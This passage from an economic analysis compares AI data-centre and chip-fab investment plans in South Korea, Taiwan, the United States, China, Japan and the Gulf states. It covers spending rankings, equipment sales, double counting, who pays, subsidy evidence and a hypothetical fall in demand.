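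South Korea's total investment in buildings, machines and other lasting assets is about 30% of its output. To meet the 2029 date, the plan would need a sum equal to nearly a third of that investment every year for three and a half years, which is another reason to doubt the date. If the data centres open in stages into the 2030s, spending will peak later and at a lower level.

### Four rankings

The Gulf states drop out of three of the four rankings because their $300 billion has no stated period.

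| Place | Headline figure | Average per year | Average year as a share of output | Public money per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | South Korea | United States | Taiwan | South Korea |
| 2 | Japan | China | South Korea | United States |
| 3 | United States | South Korea | United States | Japan |
| 4 | China | Japan | Japan | China |
| 5 | Gulf states | Taiwan | China | Taiwan |
| 6 | Taiwan | | | |

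South Korea and Japan have the largest headline figures mainly because their totals include ten years or more of expected spending, while the American figure covers only 2026. If the four hyperscalers kept spending at their 2026 rate for a decade, they would spend $7.3 trillion.

Ranked by spending as a share of economic output, Taiwan moves from last place to first and China from second to fifth. China's $118 billion a year is a third more than South Korea's $88 billion, but its economy is more than ten times as large. The Korean and Taiwanese plans therefore put a much larger share of their national economies at risk if demand for AI chips falls.

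The ranking by public money is the least certain. In 2026 the top three were almost level, with $7.8 billion in the United States, $7.7 billion in Japan and about $7 billion in South Korea. South Korea leads only because its government proposed nearly doubling its own total for 2027. Japan's industry ministry has also asked for much more in 2027, but its request covers other industries too.

China would move to first place if it carried out the draft plan for a state data-centre network, which would cost about $59 billion a year, mostly public money. The Gulf states might also rank near the top, since state funds and companies close to the ruling families lead most of their projects.

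### What chipmakers are buying

A company can announce a fab years before ordering machines for it, so equipment sales are a better measure of actual building than announcements. SEMI (2026), the chip-equipment industry's international association, compiles sales from the billings of its members and those of its Japanese counterpart, SEAJ. The figures below come from SEAJ's reports for 2025 (SEAJ, 2026) and the first quarter of 2026, and from Park Ji-eun's *한국 반도체 장비 매출 1년 새 54% 급증* (2026) for the second quarter.

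| Region | Equipment sales in 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | $49.3 billion | $22.9 billion |
| Taiwan | $31.5 billion | $19.7 billion |
| South Korea | $25.8 billion | $18.0 billion |
| North America | $10.9 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Japan | $9.5 billion | $4.6 billion |
| World | $135.1 billion | $77.1 billion |

China's $589 billion headline figure covers computing networks and excludes chipmaking equipment. China bought 37% of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2025, although export controls bar it from buying the best machines. Adding those purchases would raise its yearly total from $118 billion to about $167 billion, nearly twice South Korea's yearly average.

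North America bought only 8%. The United States is far ahead in spending on data centres, but it installs fewer chipmaking machines than South Korea or Taiwan. SEMI forecasts that spending in the Americas on equipment for fabs using 300-millimetre wafers, the largest standard size, will rise from $18.1 billion in 2026 to $40.6 billion in 2029 (Park, 2026, *AI 대호황에 반도체 장비투자 쑥…올해 1490억달러*). Even so, it expects China, Taiwan and South Korea to remain the three largest equipment markets through 2028 (Li Hsin-kai, 2026, *SEMI上修2026全球半導體設備展望，銷售額度創新高*).

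Taiwan's equipment purchases in 2025 equalled 3.4% of its output, compared with 1.4% for South Korea. Equipment already delivered, and not only TSMC's forecasts, therefore supports Taiwan's first place by share of output.

South Korea is catching up. Its machine purchases in the first half of 2026 were 32% higher than a year earlier. This growth came before the June announcement, and the machines went to existing sites, so it shows that Samsung and SK Hynix are expanding but not whether they will build in the southwest.

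Worldwide sales of semiconductor equipment reached a record $48.84 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). That brings the total for the first nine months to about $126 billion. SEMI's July forecast of $165.9 billion for the year now looks too low, since the industry would reach it even if sales fell to $40 billion in the fourth quarter.

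#### Is 800 trillion won a realistic sum?

The four southwestern fabs would cost an average of $52 billion a year over a decade. SEMI expects equipment to account for about three-quarters of world spending on 300-millimetre fabs in 2026, with $149 billion for equipment and $47.5 billion for construction. At that ratio, Samsung and SK Hynix would buy about $40 billion of equipment a year for the southwest alone. South Korea now buys about $36 billion a year, including equipment for all the sites near Seoul.

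The world market for memory-making equipment is not much bigger. SEMI forecasts just over $50 billion in 2026 and close to $80 billion in 2029, according to Read's *SEMI Projects 300mm Memory Equipment Investment to Surpass $50 Billion in 2026*. The southwestern fabs would need half of the 2029 total, while Samsung and SK Hynix also plan to equip new fabs near Seoul and their competitors expand too. So either SEMI's forecast is much too low or the two companies will take well over ten years to spend the 800 trillion won. The second seems more likely, because both have said they will build in stages.

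The supply of chipmaking machines may also set a limit. ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines, plans to raise its production capacity by 30% in 2027 and is considering another 30% in 2028. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, still expects supply to fall short of demand in both years, according to Park's *ASML "2028년까지 반도체 장비 공급 부족"…韓 최대 시장* (2026). South Korea was ASML's largest market for new machines in the third quarter, ahead of Taiwan and China.

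Samsung, SK Hynix, TSMC, Intel, Micron and Rapidus all need machines from ASML, so if they all speed up at once, some of them will have to wait. ASML and its main customers have also agreed on higher prices, which will mostly take effect from 2028.

#### Adding the tax credits

Equipment sales also allow a rough estimate of the tax credits missing from the public-money column. If every machine qualified, the credits would be worth $6.3 billion a year in the United States (35% of $18.1 billion in sales), $7.2 billion in South Korea (20% of $36 billion) and $2 billion in Taiwan (5% of about $39 billion).

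With these credits, yearly public support comes to about $21 billion in South Korea, $14 billion in the United States and $4 billion in Taiwan. South Korea still ranks first, and the United States moves clearly ahead of Japan. The true amounts are probably lower, since some machines won't qualify. But the American credit also covers buildings, which the U.S. estimate leaves out.

### Data centres that are running

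The International Data Center Authority, an industry body, counted 67.7 GW of data centres of all kinds worldwide in 2026, 43% of it in the United States, according to Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report*. The US share is the 29 GW shown in the table, more than eleven times South Korea's 2.57 GW.

Electricity use suggests that the figure of 29 GW for American data centre capacity is too low. McCarthy (2026) reported from Energy Institute statistics that American data centres consumed nearly 313 terawatt-hours in 2025, nearly 40% of the world total. That is an average of 36 GW, more than data centres with a capacity of 29 GW could use. The capacity count must leave out some sites or some of their equipment, such as cooling.

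The American lead is larger in AI computing than in data centres generally. The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters as of May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. Other countries run many ordinary data centres for websites, banks and company records, but few with large numbers of AI processors.

At full power, the first phase of South Korea's data centres could use 74 terawatt-hours a year, about an eighth of the electricity the country now generates.

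AI data centres are harder to count separately. Epoch AI tracks large ones individually, but mostly in the United States, and it can miss sites below about 100 megawatts. It includes a planned centre only if construction has started and the project has a good chance of being finished. Most of the Korean 8.4 GW would not count yet, because the government's target is for construction to begin by the first half of 2028. Much of the Gulf's 8 to 10 GW would not count yet either.

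Less careful tables mix planned and running sites. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* lists US AI clusters with 19.8 GW of power and the computing capacity of 39.7 million Nvidia H100s, about 34 times the present capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. The United States can't have had that much capacity running in 2025, so the figure almost certainly includes planned sites.

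The gigawatts may also be measured differently. Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion is per gigawatt of server power. For the whole site, including cooling, the cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt. If South Korea's 8.4 GW is the power of the whole site, it would support only about 5.7 GW of servers, and the plan's $43 billion per gigawatt would be more than 40% above Epoch AI's typical whole-site cost.

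### Counting the same money twice

The six headline figures cover different periods, and some of the money appears in more than one of them, so their total of about $3.4 trillion is meaningless.

#### A TSMC plant in Arizona

Suppose TSMC spends $15 billion in Arizona in one year. Taiwan's row includes the money because TSMC is Taiwanese, and a total for American chip factories would include it too because the plant is in Phoenix. Adding the two would count $15 billion of construction and machines as $30 billion. Taiwan's $250 billion trade pledge to the United States also covers part of the same spending, so adding the pledge could count that part a third time.

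The solution is to count either by owner, which shows who pays, or by location, which shows where the factories will be. SEMI counts by location, so a machine in Phoenix appears under North America regardless of who owns it.

SEMI's figures also help correct the estimate of Taiwan's spending as a share of output. If all chipmakers together buy $18.1 billion of machines in the Americas in 2026, their total spending on fabs there, including buildings, should be about $24 billion. Even if all of that came from TSMC, the company would have about $38 billion left for the rest of the world, or 3.9% of Taiwan's output. Allowing for its smaller projects in other countries, TSMC's spending in Taiwan is therefore probably between 4% and 6% of output. That is close to South Korea's 4.6%, but TSMC is already spending the money.

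#### Korean memory in a data centre

The second kind of double counting happens inside South Korea's own plan. For example, a data-centre owner in Ulsan might pay 100 billion won for AI servers, of which 20 billion goes to SK Hynix for the memory inside them. SK Hynix might then put 8 billion of that towards a new fab. The data-centre total would include the 100 billion won and the fab total would include the 8 billion, so together they would come to 108 billion, although the data-centre owner paid only 100 billion.

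The overlap is small for South Korea alone. Computing equipment accounts for about 375 trillion of the 550 trillion won for data centres. If 8% of that went back into Korean fabs, as in the example, the overlap would be 30 trillion won, or about 2% of the 1,350 trillion won total.

The overlap between South Korea and the United States could be much larger, because American companies buy far more servers. Thairath noted that AI spending by companies such as Google, Amazon and Meta was already increasing Samsung's and SK Hynix's profits. If the four hyperscalers spent two-thirds of their $730 billion on computing hardware and the same 8% went into Korean fabs, they would supply about $39 billion a year, three-quarters of the average yearly cost of the southwestern fabs. The 8% is invented, so this shows only how large the overlap could be. Still, a world total that adds American data centres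 to Korean memory fabs could count tens of billions of dollars twice every year.

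## Who pays, what each government wants and who bears the loss

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC pay for most of their own factories, so their shareholders would lose first if demand for AI fell. In Japan, taxpayers would be among the first to lose, because the state has provided nearly all the money for the chipmaker Rapidus. A government that pays for a factory can also set conditions, but South Korea's government has little leverage to do so.

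### Where the money comes from

| Program | Main source | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Profits of Samsung and SK Hynix | Loans for data centres; public money for research, land, power and water |
| Taiwan | TSMC's profits | Tax credits; state land and utilities |
| United States | Technology companies' cash, borrowing and share sales | Grants and tax credits for fabs; Gulf funds; investment promised in trade deals |
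| China | State funds, state banks and state companies | Private internet companies; share sales |
| Japan | State research contracts, grants and equity | TSMC's, Micron's and SoftBank's own money |
| Gulf states | Sovereign wealth funds and companies close to the ruling families | American tenants that bring their own chips; loans |

South Korea's plan depends more on borrowing than it appears from the table. If lenders cover 70% of the data centres' cost, they will supply about 385 trillion won, more than a quarter of the $880 billion.

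Japan's row in the table describes Rapidus better than the rest of the country's program, because TSMC and Micron are paying most of the cost of their Japanese plants. In China, the state owns some of the companies that will pay for the computing network.

In the OECD's database of subsidies to large manufacturers, companies based in South Korea, Japan and the United States receive most of their support as tax concessions, while Chinese companies receive more in grants and cheap loans. Subsidies to chipmakers average just over 2% of revenue worldwide but reached nearly 10% for Chinese companies in 2021 and 2022. The Chinese figure is probably too low, because the database leaves out state equity, the main tool of China's Big Fund. The OECD's earlier study *Measuring distortions in international markets*, which counted equity, found more than $50 billion of support for 21 large chip companies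 between 2014 and 2018.

### What governments ask in return

The United States attaches the most detailed conditions to its chip grants. Companies must build in the country and reach agreed milestones, and for ten years they can't make certain deals with China. Some have also promised the armed forces priority access to their technology.

The Commerce Department also negotiated a share of any unexpectedly high profits from 27 of the 40 projects it had funded by July 2025, GAO found. The typical agreement gives the government 22% of any profit above $7.7 billion, so a project that made a profit of $8.7 billion would owe $220 million. The department wants companies to forecast their profits honestly, because an applicant that predicts low profits can argue for a larger grant. It doesn't expect to collect much. But memory prices have risen so much since it set these terms that Micron's new fabs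 could have to pay.

The U.S. government gave up most of the milestones it had set for Intel in exchange for shares, but it kept one condition about manufacturing. If Intel's stake in its chipmaking business falls below 51%, the government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, according to the Congressional Research Service. This discourages Intel from selling its factories but doesn't require it to build new ones.

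Japan requires companies that receive its main chip subsidy to keep producing for at least ten years and to raise output in a shortage. It also holds shares in Rapidus and a veto over the company's major decisions. China's Big Fund takes shares too, and the country's draft plan for a national data-centre network would reserve at least 80% of the technology for Chinese suppliers. Taiwan asks for little in return for its tax credits, but it restricts which chips TSMC can make abroad.

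In the Gulf, the UAE pays for its data centres but still has to accept American terms to get the chips.

### Can Seoul hold Samsung and SK to the plan?

At the end of November, Samsung and SK Hynix were weeks away from signing agreements on the Gwangju site, according to *Chipmakers set to sign agreements for Gwangju facilities amid US tariff pressure* (Nam, 2026). The agreements should set out how much land each company will get and what infrastructure the state will supply, but they won't be binding.

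The government could hardly enforce a firmer promise. It has no large construction grant to take back, and the chipmakers can claim their tax credit at Yongin as well. Its strongest leverage is probably over electricity and water, since both are running short around Seoul and the state largely decides where to supply more. It could also attach conditions to the proposed change in competition law, but SK Hynix would probably need that change only in a downturn.

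Washington may have more influence over where Samsung builds. Nam reported that the US Trade Representative's office has cited the Gwangju complex as an example of Korean policy that adds to excess chip capacity. That criticism could become an argument for tariffs. In July, experts were already warning that President Trump would dislike such large investment in South Korea, according to *Samsung, SK, Hyundai's investment plans fuel US trade pressure concerns* (Lee, 2026).

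The complaint about excess capacity could be right by the time the Gwangju fabs open, even though there is a shortage now. If the United States offered lower tariffs in return for more fabs in the United States, Samsung could slow its work at Gwangju to pay for them, and the South Korean government would have no contract to enforce.

### Where the aims conflict

| Aim | Who pursues it most | Who else does |
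|---|---|---|
| Keep the lead in an existing product | South Korea (memory), Taiwan (advanced logic) | United States (AI models and chip design) |
| Make essential chips at home | China | United States, Japan |
| Rebuild a lost industry | Japan | United States |
| Spread industry beyond the richest regions | South Korea | China, Japan |
| Earn income after oil | UAE, Saudi Arabia | |
| Strengthen security ties with Washington | Taiwan, UAE | Japan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia |

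Some of these aims conflict. Taiwan wants 80% of the most advanced chipmaking by 2033. The US Commerce Department expects its subsidised projects to give the United States 20% of advanced logic production by 2030. If both governments mean the same kind of chip, their targets add up to the whole market and leave nothing for Rapidus or Samsung's foundry.

Memory has a similar problem. South Korea wants to keep its lead, China wants its own supply, and Japan and the United States are both paying Micron to expand. Each plan makes sense during a shortage, but together they make a glut more likely. Wang (2026) reported in *South Korea's AI memory push draws scrutiny from both Taiwan and China* that Chinese and Taiwanese observers were already studying South Korea's plan the day after the announcement, and some questioned whether the market could absorb another large expansion.

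South Korea's own aims also conflict. *South Korea bets on southwest semiconductor cluster, but key hurdles remain* (Fan, 2026) describes the plan as a response to both the demand for AI chips and the concentration of industry around Seoul. But the fastest way to make more memory is to expand the existing sites around Seoul. Building in the southwest would also spread suppliers over a wider area, according to *‘Race against time’* (Park, 2026).

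But the countries also need one another. A server in Abu Dhabi may contain Korean memory and a processor that Nvidia designed in California and TSMC made in Taiwan. TSMC and the Korean memory makers use Japanese materials. If Abu Dhabi builds its full campus, it will help pay for fabs in Taiwan and South Korea. China, by contrast, wants to replace its foreign suppliers.

### Do subsidies create new factories?

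To estimate what subsidies add, economists compare places or companies that received more support with others that received less.

Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025), in *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, found that American counties that already had chip plants gained about 110 more chip jobs each than counties with other high-tech industries, or roughly 16,400 jobs across 149 counties. They also found that the 83 counties with fabs gained 180 more jobs each than counties with other kinds of chip facility, or about 14,900 in total. The increase began around June 2021, when the Senate passed a forerunner of the act, so companies may have started hiring because they expected subsidies.

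Two economists who commented on the study questioned this explanation. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich pointed out that the comparison counties had almost no chip workers, so they couldn't show how chip employment would have changed without the act. There was also a worldwide chip shortage at the time, and chip employment in Germany seems to have grown similarly. Pinelopi Goldberg noted that the American gains had almost entirely disappeared by February 2025, partly because Intel was cutting jobs.

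The study is therefore weak evidence that the act created lasting jobs, and even weaker evidence on whether the act achieved its main purpose, a more secure supply of chips. The important questions for that purpose, as Goldberg argued, are whether the new fabs produce chips, how advanced those chips are and what they cost.

The record of individual projects is also mixed. By July 2025 only one subsidised project was complete, TSMC's first fab in Arizona. TSMC had started building it before the CHIPS Act became law but received $2.9 billion for it, according to GAO. TSMC may have expected a subsidy when it started, so the timing doesn't prove the money was wasted.

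Other companies waited to build. The Congressional Research Service cites local reports that GlobalFoundries held back its construction plans for a New York fab until the act passed. TSMC delayed its second Arizona fab by at least a year, citing uncertainty about federal money as one reason. Subsidies therefore probably affected when some companies built, although a company negotiating for a grant has good reason to say it can't go ahead without one.

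#### Evidence from other industries

The OECD's *The market implications of industrial subsidies* (2025) examines 482 large manufacturers in 14 industries between 2005 and 2022. Governments choose which companies to help, and if a state mostly supports those that are already growing, its subsidies will appear to cause growth. The study uses two statistical methods to separate the effect of the subsidies from that choice.

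They estimated that extra subsidies worth 1% of a company's revenue raised its share of the world market by 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points in a year. That is sizeable, since the typical company's share moved by only about 0.12 points a year. But they found no clear increase in investment relative to the size of companies' existing factories. Tax concessions did better than grants or cheap loans. The subsidised companies may have gained customers by lowering their prices or by discouraging competitors from investing.

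A later OECD summary attributes about 22% of growing companies' market-share gains between 2005 and 2023 to subsidies. For Chinese companies the figure is almost 60%.

These results may understate the effect of chip subsidies on investment. The study mostly tested for effects in the same year, but a fab takes several years to plan and build. It also covers industries such as steel and shipbuilding, and it leaves out state equity.

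#### The case for paying anyway

A subsidy can succeed even if it adds no factories worldwide. If a grant moves a chip factory from Taiwan to Arizona, the United States gains some protection against losing its chip supply in a war over Taiwan. Japan hopes to get the same benefit from Rapidus.

Mike Schmidt, who ran the CHIPS program under President Biden, called the CHIPS Act a "critical catalyst" for TSMC's investment in Arizona and argued that tariffs alone would not be enough. *Chipping Away*, from the conservative think tank American Compass, similarly points out that TSMC kept raising its Arizona pledge as the subsidies became available. But TSMC made its latest and largest increases under the threat of tariffs, so subsidies don't explain all of its investment.

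The security may also be expensive. ABC News' *Biden's big semiconductor law will ramp up US chip production* describes a study in which the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, expected the act to increase production at a high cost. The institute warned that reaching a 20% share of advanced chips would take more subsidies, skilled workers and electricity.

Governments also pay to get fabs built sooner, as Japan did for TSMC's first Kumamoto plant. An early fab is especially valuable in a shortage, when carmakers and other customers may have to stop work because they lack a cheap chip.

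The case for subsidizing the machines in Korean memory fabs is weaker, because SK Hynix is so profitable now that it would probably buy most of its machines without a tax credit. The government has a better case for spending on power lines, water and the air base, which the chipmakers can't move themselves.

### If demand falls 30% short in 2028

Suppose that at the end of 2028 customers want 30% less AI computing than data-centre owners had planned to supply. This is a hypothetical scenario, not a forecast.

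The effect on chipmakers could be much larger than 30%. In an invented example, data centres start the year with 100 units of computing and plan to reach 150. They also need to replace 17 units of old equipment, so they plan to buy 67. If demand is only 105, they need 5 additional units and 17 replacements, or 22 in total. Their purchases are two-thirds below plan, even though people are using slightly more AI than before.

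Who loses first depends on when the owners notice the excess capacity. If they notice in January, they cancel orders, and the chipmakers bear most of the loss. If they notice in December, they have already paid for 150 units, 45 of which stand idle, so they and their lenders lose first. The chipmakers then lose the following year's orders.

| Program | Who loses first | Who loses next | Easiest to delay | Hardest to stop |
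|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Shareholders of Samsung and SK Hynix | The treasury and the southwest | New machines; data centres not yet begun | The move of the air base |
| Taiwan | TSMC's shareholders | The treasury and local suppliers | New plants in Taiwan | Plants in Arizona |
| United States | Shareholders of technology companies | Lenders to developers | Data centres not yet begun | Long leases and computing contracts |
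| China | State funds and state companies | State banks and local governments | Private data centres | The state's computing network |
| Japan | Taxpayers and SoftBank's shareholders | Banks, where the state has not guaranteed their loans | The second Kumamoto plant | Rapidus |
| Gulf states | Sovereign wealth funds | Lenders and foreign partners | Later phases in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia | The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi |

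**South Korea.** Samsung and SK Hynix would sell fewer chips and get less for each one. Foreign investors own roughly half of each company, so they would bear much of the first loss. But the national pension fund is also a large shareholder, and the government relies on taxes from the chip boom.

The two companies could limit the damage by leaving the new buildings in the southwest empty. The region would have a harder time, because by late 2028 the state should have spent heavily on power and water and moved the air force, but few of the factory jobs would exist. Construction of most data centres should only just have begun, so SK, GS and Naver could still cancel much of the work.

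**Taiwan.** High-performance computing brings in 68% of TSMC's revenue. If those orders came in two-thirds below plan, total revenue would be about 45% below plan, although some of this computing is unrelated to AI. TSMC has enough cash to survive that. If it delayed new plants, it might start with those in Taiwan, because it could lose tariff relief if it stopped work in Arizona. Workers and suppliers in Taiwan would then lose more than they would from the fall in demand alone.

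**United States.** Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta could stop ordering servers within months and would still earn money from their other businesses. Smaller developers with one tenant and large debts would be in more danger. If Anthropic couldn't make the minimum payments in its computing contracts, Google, Amazon and Microsoft would bear the loss. Taxpayers have less at stake, mainly through tax credits for new fabs and the government's shares in Intel.

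**China.** If demand fell, the first effect might be a shorter wait for Huawei's AI chips, since the company can't make enough for its customers now. Any losses would probably fall on older data centres, which already have trouble finding customers. State companies might keep building data centres because the network is part of a national plan. State banks could also extend loans to struggling data centres, so the losses might take years to appear.

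**Japan.** Even if Rapidus kept to its schedule, it would face the fall in its first year of mass production, with no older products to bring in revenue. The government could stop funding it and lose most of what it has spent, or spend more on a fab without enough customers. Micron and TSMC could slow their Japanese plants more easily because both have profitable factories elsewhere.

**The Gulf states.** Abu Dhabi could lose rent from its data centres and money on its shares in AI companies. The state has enough money to wait for demand to recover, but its chips would become outdated in the meantime. Saudi Arabia's Humain has built less, so it could cancel more, but it would find it harder to raise outside money for the rest. If the fall in AI investment also slowed the world economy, oil prices would probably drop when the funds needed more cash.
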